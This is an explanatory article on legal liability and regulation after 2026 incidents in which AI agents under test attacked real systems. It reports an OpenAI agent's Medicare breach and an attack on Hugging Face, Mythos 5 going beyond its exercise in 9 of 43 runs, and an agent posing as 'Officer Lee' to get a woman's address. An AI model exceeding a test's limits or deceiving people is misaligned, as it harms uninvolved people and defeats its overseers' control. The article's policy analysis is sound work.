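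OpenAI is unlikely to face charges. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime, had not begun an investigation and saw no need for further action at that stage. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article on the news aggregator HeadTopics, says that the agent broke no current law. The lack of charges is poor evidence for that claim, because nobody had formally reported a crime for the police to investigate.

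On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review by its own agencies, but it did not publish the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The recommendations include considering compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. The government also promised a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. None of this is law yet, and the government plans to introduce its bill in 2027. The parliamentary committee had not published a final report by early December 2026.

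The US FTC confirmed in late September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Associated Press, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). On 14 October it sent the two companies civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. Citing an unnamed source, Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency wants documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and plans to make senior executives testify. By early December, no FTC lawsuit against either company over the incidents had become public.

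The request for marketing material makes sense because the FTC can punish companies that deceive consumers. A break-in at another company is not in itself a deceptive sale to a consumer, so the agency would have a simpler case if a developer had promised customers safeguards it lacked.

The White House has also demanded that AI companies report incidents. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal body that oversees AI, said that notifying the victims and repairing the harm was "not optional". Curi and colleagues note that its statement specified no penalties. Unless Congress or a regulator adds some, a company that doesn't report an incident may face only the government's disapproval.

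In a complaint dated 17 November, California cites the attack on Hugging Face and seeks civil penalties from OpenAI, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. The state alleges that the company tested highly capable hacking models without proper oversight and misled the public. The case could lead to an early ruling on what a developer owes the people whom its agents attack during a test.

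### Negligence, strict liability and duties on developers

Under the law of negligence, a developer or user of an AI agent pays for harm if it failed to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant should have taken a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

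Suppose watching a test run live costs $50 and an attack on a real person or company does $100,000 of damage on average. Anthropic's first search found attacks on real systems in 6 of 141,006 runs. At that rate, the expected damage is about $4 a run, so leaving a run unwatched would not be negligent. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs at AISI. If each of those 9 had done $100,000 of damage, the expected damage would be about $21,000 a run, and leaving one unwatched would be plainly negligent. A verdict could depend on which rate applies to the test, and the developer usually holds the logs that would help decide this.

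Strict liability avoids that argument, because whoever is responsible for the agent must pay for the harm it does, however careful they were. The security writer Bruce Schneier compares a rogue agent to a dog that bites someone. "You can't say 'not my fault, the dog went rogue,'" he told the Daily Caller News Foundation. Under the traditional common law rule, an owner was strictly liable only if he knew that his dog was dangerous, though many American states have dropped that condition. Even if the condition applied to AI agents, a large developer would find it hard to claim, after the incidents of 2026, that it did not know its agents could be dangerous.

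Strict liability also gives developers a reason to run fewer dangerous tests as well as to run each one more carefully. But it makes them pay for accidents that no sensible precaution would have prevented, which a large company can absorb more easily than a small one. It also doesn't settle who should be liable for an agent. Schneier would hold whoever releases the agent responsible, but in the debt collector's case the firm that set the task also had some control over what the agent did.

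American officials have leaned towards holding developers liable but have not agreed on a rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI creators should be "liable for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. Rebekah Jurata, the president's nominee for a senior Treasury post, would not say who should be responsible if a rogue agent moved money out of a customer's bank account. Ferguson suggested that developers should be liable when they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test that ends in a hack, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. This is compatible with his dissent over Rytr, which concerned misuse by customers, because in a test the developer gives the instructions.

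Victims can also bring product liability claims, which require them to show that the product was defective but not that its maker was careless. A New York enforcement attorney said in November that an agent's terms of service might not fully protect its makers from such claims, according to *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers* (Hill, 2026). In the European Union, a directive that extends strict product liability to software applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so the woman whose address "Officer Lee" obtained could not claim under it unless somebody used the address to harm her.

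Lawsuits do little when the loss is small or the victim never learns of it. The woman would probably never find out that a machine had asked for her address. This is a reason to put duties directly on developers and have a regulator enforce them.

The Australian review suggested one such duty, backed by a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit the offence if its AI model acted harmfully and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Prosecutors would have to prove what the model did and what the company neglected, but not what either intended. Britain's similarly named offence of failing to prevent fraud, in force since September 2025, works differently because it requires an employee or another person connected with the company to have committed fraud. Prosecutors would therefore still have to prove human intent.

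A company can avoid a duty to report incidents by never searching for them. OpenAI, for example, found the Medicare break-in by searching old logs. HeadTopics says that Australia is expected to give companies some protection from penalties if they report on time. That would reward companies that search, but those that expect to find problems may still choose not to unless the law also requires them to search.
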